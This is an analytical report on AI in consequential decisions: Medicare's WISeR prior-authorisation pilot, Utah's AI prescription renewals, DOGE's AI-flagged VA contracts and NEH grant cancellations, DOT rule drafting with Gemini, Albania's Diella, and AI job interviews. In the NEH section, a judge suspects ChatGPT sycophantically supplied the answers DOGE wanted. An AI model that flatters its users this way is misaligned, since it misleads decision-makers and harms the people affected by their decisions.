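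Reversal rates cover only the refusals that patients appealed. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, 20 patients appeal and 18 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if the other 9,980 were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

In general, if a share *a* of refusals goes to appeal and a share *r* of those appeals succeeds, the error rate lies between

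lowest possible error rate = a × r

highest possible error rate = a × r + (1 − a)

This assumes that appeals always reach the right answer. If half the patients appealed and 75% of them won, the range for the share of denials that were wrong would narrow to between 37.5% and 87.5%. Either figure would reflect badly on the insurer.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the share of appeals that succeed higher than the share of all denials that were wrong. But patients who are very ill, or whose doctors have no time to help, may give up even though they are entitled to treatment. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sent a document that was missing the first time. In that case the patient should have had the treatment, but the reviewer may have judged the original file correctly.

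An insurer could measure its error rate by having independent clinicians decide a random sample of denials again, including those nobody contested, without seeing the original decisions. If they found 80 mistakes in 400 cases, the error rate would be about 20%, give or take four percentage points. No such sample has become public in either lawsuit so far.

### WISeR: software may approve but not refuse

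Private insurers routinely require doctors to get permission before a treatment, a process called prior authorisation. Traditional Medicare rarely required this, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, extended the practice through a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run until the end of 2031. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites a KFF estimate that it would affect 207,500 people in the first year.

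CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out the rules. The agency chose treatments that can usually wait and that it suspected of overuse or fraud. They include steroid injections for back pain, implants that stimulate nerves, fusion of the neck vertebrae, keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, treatment for impotence and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. The rules exclude emergency care.

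A private technology company handles the requests in each state. A doctor sends it the patient's documents, and the company compares them with Medicare's existing coverage rules. Its software may approve a request without human review, but a human clinician with relevant expertise must review any denial. The doctor can then resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor may also treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare and appeal if it refuses to pay. Doctors who skip the request have their bills reviewed afterwards.

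WISeR therefore falls on the fourth step for approvals, which software may make alone, and on the second step for refusals. This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, since a mistaken approval mainly costs Medicare money.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would use this permission to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found the exchange among about 1,000 pages of records that it obtained by suing CMS. Approving every request involves no judgement by software or people, so the number of automatic decisions in WISeR may be a poor measure of how much work the AI does. Little is known about the AI systems, including how the companies tested them.

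### Paying contractors for what they refuse

CMS pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, so they earn money from refusals that stand but not from approvals. The June 2025 rules contain several corrections for this incentive. A company receives only one payment for repeated refusals of the same treatment for the same patient within 120 days, and it loses the payment if the patient's doctor wins an appeal. CMS also subtracts the share of claims that Medicare would have refused anyway and adjusts payments for quality.

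Suppose a treatment costs $10,000 on average, Medicare already refused 3% of such claims, and the company keeps a hypothetical 10% of the savings. The company then earns $970 for each refusal that isn't overturned. EFF found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%, so a company with the worst score would still receive $873. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the programme, which is a bigger threat than a low score. CMS amended the payment terms in December 2025, according to its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), so the details may differ from those of June.

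Taking back the payment after a successful appeal deters only wrongful refusals that somebody appeals. If few patients appeal, a company can profit from wrongful refusals that the agency's audits miss. This means a company gains nothing financially by giving its clinicians more time to find reasons to approve, though it doesn't establish that clinicians refuse more because of the money.

CMS has evidence that prior authorisation can save money. After it introduced the process for some hospital outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, Medicare's half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. In an earlier trial covering non-emergency ambulance journeys, evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, not a share of what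 they refuse, so these results support checking some treatments in advance more than they support WISeR's way of paying for the checks.

### Delays and refusals in the first year

Within weeks of the launch, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters, which became public in October.

| Company and state | What CMS raised | The company's reply |
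|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and had resolved most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters had gone out | The problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of refusals | None released |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after an extension | None released |

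The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request in EFF's records waited 83 days. The Office of Sen. Cantwell's *WISeR Snapshot Report* found that approval of an urgent request at the University of Washington's medical system used to take one day and took 15 to 20 days under WISeR. In a survey of 16 hospitals in the state, approvals that once took about two weeks took four to eight weeks. Washington's delays may be worse than average. In September, Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reported that CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a plan for meeting the 72-hour limit.

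Medical staff in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. Their complaints are good evidence of distress, but not of how common it was. Hanson points out that the letters don't show whether patients lost care they needed.

EFF found that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. These numbers are hard to interpret because CMS picked treatments it suspected of overuse, so many refusals were likely, and some may have followed from a missing document. A doctor who resubmits a request several times can also add several refusals for one patient. According to the letter from members of Congress, CMS had not released comprehensive data by June.

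Even a large drop in spending will not prove the reviews work. On the day WISeR started, CMS also introduced a flat rate for skin substitutes, as Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* notes. That rate would probably have reduced Medicare's spending on them even without AI.

In May, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies, Hanson reports. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the notice substantially affected patients' and providers' rights and obligations, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on spending money on the programme,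 but that bill stalled. The temporary law that now funds WISeR expires on 11 December.

Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) describes an exemption that lets providers with an approval rate of at least 80% skip the approval process for a year. A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to the programme. Waiting 15 days for an answer about a knee operation is unpleasant, but the same delay for some cancer treatments could do lasting damage.

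### Utah's prescription trial

While software in WISeR helps decide whether Medicare will pay, an AI in Utah helps decide whether a patient should keep taking a drug. The state announced in January 2026 that the company Doctronic would run the first US programme in which an AI may legally participate in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its own requirements under a scheme for testing new technology, and that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

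The AI in Utah's pilot can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed professional has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the trial covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients confirm that they are in Utah, name the drug and a local pharmacy, upload an identity document and a selfie, and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The software then checks whether the drug might be unsafe for them. It sends uncertain cases to a human clinician, and the trial excludes high-risk drugs, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

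Doctors were due to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to automate them fully soon. The trial was therefore on the second step, with permission to move to the fourth. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work".

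During the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors therefore disagreed with about six or seven recommended renewals for every 100 requests. Without review, those patients would have received drugs that a doctor would not have renewed on the same terms.

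Some of these disagreements may have been trivial, and the doctor may not always have been right. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and if they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, automation bias could have raised agreement. Utah's AI office has started an independent review, which would be most useful if outside doctors decided the same cases without seeing the AI's answer.

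A trial of this size is also likely to miss rare harms. If the AI's renewals seriously injured one patient in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious injuries among the first 250 patients. Agreement with doctors is a better early measure because disagreements are more common than injuries, but most disagreements are probably about something less serious than a dangerous drug interaction.

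Doctronic's earlier research doesn't fill this gap. In a 2025 company study, its system reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases and chose a matching treatment plan in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Renewing a drug involves a different risk, because the patient's situation may have changed since the first prescription. For example, the patient may have developed kidney disease or started another medicine and not mentioned it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the trial should require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider. It compared the AI to doctors, who also renew prescriptions with incomplete information. That comparison is fair, but a doctor who reviews the AI's work from the same incomplete file will miss the same facts.

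Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions. The board's head said he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. None of the five AI specialists overseeing the trial is a doctor. Supporters can reply that some patients now run out of medicine because they cannot afford or arrange an appointment, so the AI should be compared both with a careful doctor and with getting no renewal.

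Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. Doctors who renew a dangerous drug carelessly can lose their licence and face a lawsuit. Politico reported in January that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance covering the AI. Insurance can compensate an injured patient, but no individual's career depends on the decision, so the state has to rely largely on its power to end the agreement to deter careless renewals, as licensing does for doctors.

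Letting software approve requests while people handle the doubtful cases is riskier for Utah's prescription renewals than for insurance decisions in WISeR. An insurer that wrongly approves a request wastes money, but wrongly approving a prescription can put someone on a harmful drug. Wrongly refusing one usually sends the patient to a doctor. A law that requires a clinician only for refusals would therefore leave the more dangerous mistake to the software.

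### What a clinician's signature guarantees

Laws on insurance refusals differ in how much they require of the clinician. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a doctor or another professional with relevant expertise to review a refusal on medical grounds, and the insurer must consider the patient's circumstances. A California law in force since January 2025 bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* describes these state efforts and the dispute over WISeR as part of a wider interest in keeping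 human reviewers.

Requiring only that a doctor approve each refusal would not have stopped Cigna, since its doctors did approve them. The California and Arizona laws are better because they specify what the doctor has to do. But when Cigna was refusing 300,000 claims in two months, many states already required medical directors to review patient files. The practice came to light because journalists obtained internal records, not because a regulator had checked how long the reviews took. Without such records, a regulator can't tell from a signature whether the doctor spent a second or an hour on the case.

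CMS has built more checking into WISeR. It can audit whether refusals follow Medicare's coverage rules, which may reveal mistakes that no patient appealed. It also collects the number of approvals and refusals, the results of resubmissions and how long patients wait for a decision. The published list of measures leaves out how long clinicians spend on each file and how often they reject the software's suggestion.

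EFF returned to this problem in October, when it released a second batch of records. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) presents them as evidence for stronger legal limits. EFF asked whether reviewers had the time and authority to overrule the software, according to *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (The Dispute Index, 2026). CMS's description of the programme says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, but this does not show how much time they have.

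A rule that clinicians must sign refusals also does nothing for patients who get no answer. A patient whose request sits in a queue for 83 days goes without treatment in that time, as if it had been refused, but no clinician has to sign anything. A deadline helps only if missing it has consequences, such as automatic approval of the request. That would give the companies a reason to hire enough reviewers, though it would also let some unnecessary treatment through.

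The two companies would need only about seven full-time clinicians between them to review WISeR's refusals properly, assuming ten minutes for each of 20,000 refusals in three months. At the same rate, Cigna would have needed about 156 doctors for its 300,000 refusals in two months. CMS could require the companies to record when a clinician opened each file, how long the review took and whether the clinician changed the software's answer. It could also test the clinicians by giving them plainly valid requests marked for refusal.

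## Governments that use AI to draft rules and award contracts

Medicare's trial applies existing coverage rules to one patient at a time. Governments have also begun to use AI to write rules and to pick contracts and grants for cancellation, and Albania wants AI to help award public tenders. In these uses, one badly written instruction can affect thousands of people at once. Governments tend to announce such programmes long before the software works.

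### Gemini at the US Department of Transportation

A US agency that wants a new regulation usually publishes a proposal with its reasons, invites public comments and then issues a final version. A White House office reviews the important drafts. Writing and revising a complex rule can take months or years.

In December 2025, the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could speed up the drafting of rules. ProPublica reconstructed the demonstration from records and interviews with staff. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed keywords into Gemini and got a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people have to obey. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and staff would do the rest and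 catch its errors.

The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting in January 2026 that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule, and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. He said he didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one: "We want good enough." The department's rules govern the safety of aircraft and gas pipelines. Mike Horton, its acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to letting a high school intern write the rules.

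Formally, Gemini only drafts a recommended text, and officials decide whether to propose it. But the draft determines what reviewers debate, and a hurried reviewer may never ask which exemptions or alternatives it left out. Experienced rule writers and lawyers are the most likely to ask, but the department's workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by almost 4,000 since Trump's second term began, and the losses include more than 100 lawyers.

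The plan had produced little when it became public. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished. Since then, no one appears to have publicly identified any transport rule in force as Gemini's work. Zerzan called his department the "point of the spear", but a senior technology official in the administration thought this was "very much a marketing thing".

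In July 2025, The Washington Post obtained a presentation on an earlier, much bigger plan. In it, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then associated with Elon Musk, proposed using AI to help abolish half of all federal regulations by January 2026. DOGE promised to save "93% of Man Hours", according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, which found that the expected large number of rule changes had not reached the White House for review.

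Other agencies have taken smaller steps. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) lists tools that sort public comments and a Treasury tool that can find regulations to rescind and draft the documents. Software that groups comments by theme could lead officials to overlook a single engineer's warning about a brake design, which may matter more than 10,000 form letters.

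### The "munchable" contracts

In February 2025, President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had at least 76,000 contracts. DOGE sent the VA Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care. He started on 17 March and used AI to help write the first version of his tool the next day. ProPublica obtained the tool's code and the list it produced.

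The tool gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract's value. In a second pass, it judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for something the VA could cancel. Its instructions were to spare direct patient care and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves. ProPublica separately analyzed the prompts and found that they did not explain which contracts the law required or what counted as a core medical service.

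The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Some of its mistakes are well documented:

| Contract | What the model returned | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,100 contracts | A value of $34 million each | Some were worth as little as $35,000 |
| Maintenance of ceiling lifts that move patients | "Not found" for every detail, but still munchable | The lifts are safety equipment for patients and staff |
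| Internet service for VA offices | Too remote from patient care, and staff could probably provide it | The VA needs an internet connection |
| Checks of medical records and billing | Essential, but an administrative "soft service" | The instructions did not say whether to keep or cancel such services |

The wrong values were the easiest errors to catch, because 1,100 contracts at $34 million each would have been worth about $37 billion, and the correct figures were in public databases. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the values. The ceiling lift case is more worrying because the model treated missing information as a reason to cancel. ProPublica also found that every change made to the instructions in response to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, and none corrected for flagging too many.

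Lavingia said that he passed the list to VA employees and that nobody ended a contract "without human review". The VA described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. Employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff who wanted to save a contract sometimes had only a few hours to respond, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. It is unclear whether staff got more time or space to defend the contracts on his list.

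ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. It later reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee had counted 655 cancelled contracts, whether or not the tool had flagged them. If their count was complete, the VA had cancelled between 1% and 33% of the flagged contracts by then. Reviewers may have rejected most of the tool's suggestions or may not have reached them yet. The VA could settle this by publishing what happened to each flagged contract, but two senators said a list of cancellations it gave them in May 2025 was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", according to ProPublica.

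### A signature as a "fig leaf"

Much more is known about a similar exercise at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, because grant holders sued and obtained emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) explains how DOGE chose them.

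Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked about each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT had to answer yes or no and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes and for a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps. The reason it gave for the book project was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

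Judge Colleen McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what DOGE wanted to hear and supplied it. If so, this was the kind of sycophancy that China's army newspaper warned its officers about. But the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any humanities project relates to diversity "at all". Asking ChatGPT a neutral question about the same descriptions, with a definition of DEI, would help to separate the two explanations.

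DOGE did not tell the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had produced the reasons. McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants that had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh rejected the request, and Fox sent the cancellation letters under McDonald's name.

In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations had violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that Congress had never given DOGE the power to make them. She called McDonald's signature "simply a fig leaf". The government had described ChatGPT as an "intermediary step", according to the SDNY Blog. McMahon wrote that the government "cannot escape liability for DOGE's work by scapegoating ChatGPT", the Miami Herald reported. She said DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and set the criterion.

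She ordered the government to rescind the cancellations. It appealed in July, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### When a public body may delegate

McMahon did not bar officials from using AI. If McDonald himself had used ChatGPT to sort the grants by the same criteria, DOGE's lack of authority would not have been an issue, but the cancellations would still have been unconstitutional. As the law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) notes, she called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", so the government is responsible for how it uses ChatGPT.

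Administrative law, which governs what public agencies may do, has long dealt with a similar problem. Legislatures give power to agencies that know more than the legislators and may pursue their own aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests that when people delegate the governance of AI to AI systems, they should apply the conditions that US law places on the power given to agencies. These conditions are also useful when delegating other public decisions to AI.

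Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit if it wants the agency to settle a major question. The agency has to consider the evidence and give its actual reasons, not ones it thought of afterwards. When it makes a rule, it normally has to let the public comment. By analogy, an official could let a model work out the details of a safety threshold, as long as a person had set clear criteria, someone accountable accepted or rejected the result, and the people affected had a say. Caputo would consider reserving some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, for people or close human supervision.

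DOGE's review would have failed most of these tests. An undefined "DEI" is hardly an intelligible principle. The spreadsheet gave a separate DEI rationale for each grant, but McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" after the Biden administration, which casts doubt on those rationales.

The duty to give reasons is also a problem for the Department of Transportation's plan. An agency explains its decision in a rule's preamble, and a court may strike down a rule that the agency has not justified. Yet the presenter dismissed most of what goes into a preamble as "word salad". If officials decide first and then have Gemini write a justification, the text may read well but omit the reasons they acted on.

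A model's explanation is harder to check than an official's. The humanities plaintiffs could question Fox and McDonald under oath and compare their answers with their emails. Someone could also have asked ChatGPT why it flagged the plastics project, but its answer would have been newly generated text rather than a record of how it had decided. But Caputo thinks tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and written reasoning could eventually reveal more about its decisions than we can learn about people's. These tools are still imperfect, so for now an agency has to be able to defend a decision without relying on the model's explanation.

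### Counting AI in the US government

The federal inventory of AI uses grew about fivefold in two years, from 710 entries for 2023 to more than 1,700 in the first combined list for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. GAO (2026) also reports that agencies' use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024.

It is harder to tell how many of these uses matter to people's lives. In the first combined list for 2024, agencies classed 227 uses, or about 13%, as affecting rights or safety. In April 2025, the White House budget office's memo M-25-21 replaced that category with "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. A change in the share after 2024 could therefore come from the new definition rather than from a change in how agencies use AI. The totals are also hard to compare, because the main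 list for 2025 left out everyday commercial tools, which made growth look smaller than it was.

For high-impact uses, M-25-21 requires agencies to test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. People must be able to oversee the system and intervene, and those it affects must have a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. After that, they must stop any use that does not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

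The government does not appear to have published a count of the agencies that comply. Agencies classify their own uses, so a count would also depend on how honestly they apply the definition. The VA could argue that Lavingia's list was not a principal basis for any cancellation, because staff reviewed the contracts. An agency can thus use a quick human check to justify skipping the tests that would show whether the check works. Testing the tool on 100 contracts that experts had already judged would probably have shown that it tended to flag anything it lacked information about.

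The inventories also depend on agencies knowing what their staff do. McDonald could not have listed DOGE's use of ChatGPT, because he didn't know about it. Lavingia built his first version in two days. An annual list made for planned purchases and long-running systems can easily miss a script that someone writes in a day and runs for a week, even if it affects 2,000 contracts.

### Albania's AI minister

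In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a member of his cabinet. It would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). However, the decree that created the virtual ministry made Rama directly responsible for it, according to the Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*.

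Diella does not appear to have awarded any tenders by December 2026. In the spring, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had no objections and that the government was ready to start building the system (Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*). In the autumn, when he presented a new purchasing model, he still described the work as about to begin (Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set a target of autumn 2027 for bringing AI into procurement (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*).

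The plan has also become more modest. The original announcement put Diella on the fourth step of delegation, where the AI acts alone. The government now says technology will support every stage but people will make the decisions. The Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a design in which a procurement expert reviews each of Diella's recommendations before it becomes official, which would put Diella on the second step.

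Diella could still make some kinds of corruption harder. It is supposed to collect a company's details from more than 40 public registers, so an official could no longer lose or alter a bidder's documents. Every step would leave a record, and anyone with a complaint could have people go through the process again by hand.

But a tender can be rigged before anyone submits a bid, for example by describing the goods so narrowly that only one company can supply them. Diella would help write these descriptions and set price limits, so the people who configure it would gain influence. The agency that developed it is under investigation. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director (Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025)). The prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging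 tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The allegations don't concern Diella's output.

Rama's figures suggest that ordinary reforms can achieve a lot. He says that direct negotiations without competition fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, before Diella had any part in awarding contracts. About 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bidder in 2025. If that share falls after Diella starts work, it would be some evidence that the system helps, though colluding companies can also lower it by submitting fake competing bids.

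### The Emirates' plans for laws and services

The United Arab Emirates has announced a larger role for AI in lawmaking. In April 2025, its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The office's system is meant to link the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. It later said that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026.

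Both roles are advisory, so they belong on the first or second step. The 70% figure was a forecast, and nobody appears to have publicly identified an Emirati law as the system's work. Mistakes may be harder to catch than in the United States, because the Federal National Council, which reviews bills, can only advise.

The Emirates have gone further with routine services. Abu Dhabi wants to be an "AI-native" government by 2027, and in October 2025 it presented an agent in its TAMM app that can renew licences and pay bills for residents. The agent acts by itself, but it mostly carries out transactions whose outcome is already clear, which are less consequential than a decision to refuse a licence.

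### Speed and consistency

The best argument for AI in government is that slow decisions also hurt people. The VA receives more than 2 million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide one, according to an internal email from March 2025 that ProPublica obtained. A small pilot had processed 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and the official who wrote the email wanted to raise that to 30%. Over a full year, that would mean about 600,000 quick decisions instead of 60,000. Disability claims are also better suited to automation than Lavingia's contracts were, because the law defines who qualifies and a veteran can appeal.

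Supporters also expect software to treat similar cases alike, where two officials might disagree, but asking the same question every time does not guarantee this. McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants that related to inclusiveness and cancelled others. Software can also repeat one mistake across a thousand files, as it did with the $34 million contracts, whereas a careless official affects only the files he or she handles. But Caputo points out that a faulty algorithm is often easier to correct than a biased person. The VA could have fixed the contract values for all 1,100 files at once, but only if someone noticed the error before the cancellations went out.

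### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

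Burnham was mainly worried that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In everyday government, a promise of human control would change little by itself, because people controlled DOGE's review of the humanities grants throughout. They chose the question, accepted the answers and overruled the official Congress had put in charge. Disclosure and independent checks would have been more useful, since McDonald did not know that DOGE was using ChatGPT.

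The compact is still a proposal. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI but has indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September.

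## Companies: hiring, shareholder votes and AI agents

Outsiders know less about how companies use AI in decisions than about how government agencies do, because a company usually doesn't have to explain a decision such as turning down a job applicant. A US agency has to give reasons for a new rule, and a court can make it hand over its emails about a cancelled grant. The best evidence on companies comes from a field experiment, a lawsuit and Anthropic's records of how people use its agents.

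### AI job interviews in the Philippines

PSG Global Solutions recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) used them to test whether an AI could conduct the interviews. They randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applications to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter. For another 13,396, the applicant could choose between the two.

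The agent turns the applicant's speech into text, has a large language model write a reply and reads the reply aloud. It tells applicants at the start that it is an AI and that a human recruiter will make the hiring decision. It then follows the same interview guide that the recruiters use, which covers up to 14 topics such as work experience and willingness to do shifts, and asks follow-up questions. Applicants who complete the interview take a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviews the recording, transcript and test scores and decides whether to offer a job.

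In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, an increase of 12%, or about one extra offer for every 97 applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Most of these gains come from the extra offers, since the share of offers that led to a hire who stayed at least a month rose by only about 4%. That share would probably have fallen if the firm had simply lowered its standards. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes this result as narrower than the others.

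The results were better than the firm's recruiters had expected. In a survey, 61% of them predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15% predicted more offers. Most applicants accepted the AI, though 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems. Among applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI. This figure may have been raised by the way the choice was offered, because the AI agent called applicants who hadn't chosen in time and explained how it worked before asking them to decide.

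The reason the AI group did better is less clear. AI interviews covered more topics on average, and the applicants' answers had more of the features that predict an offer. But the experiment also changed who evaluated the applicants. Human interviewers evaluated the applicants they had interviewed, while recruiters who had not taken part in the AI interviews evaluated those applicants. Some recruiters may be more generous to people they haven't spoken to. An extra group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another evaluated, would have separated the effect of the AI interviewer from the effect of changing the evaluator.

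The voice agent was on the first step of delegation, since it gathered information and people decided. But using it led recruiters to give more weight to the language test and less to the interview. A much simpler program had more influence on who was rejected. It scored online applicants by how much detail they had entered when they first expressed interest, and the firm screened out those below a threshold before any interview.

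Call centres suit this kind of automation because staff turnover is very high and recruiters can make an offer to everyone who is good enough. Jabarian, one of the researchers, said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI is probably best for high-volume, structured roles. He became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the experiment, but the researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

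### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it and was rejected every time, according to *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025). He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its tools for scoring, sorting, ranking and screening applicants discriminate against older people, among others.

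The age claim relies on "disparate impact", the rule that a practice can be illegal if it harms one group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal law on age discrimination does not give job applicants this protection. Two federal appeals courts have taken the same view, HR Dive reports, but the California court hearing the case ruled the other way in 2017.

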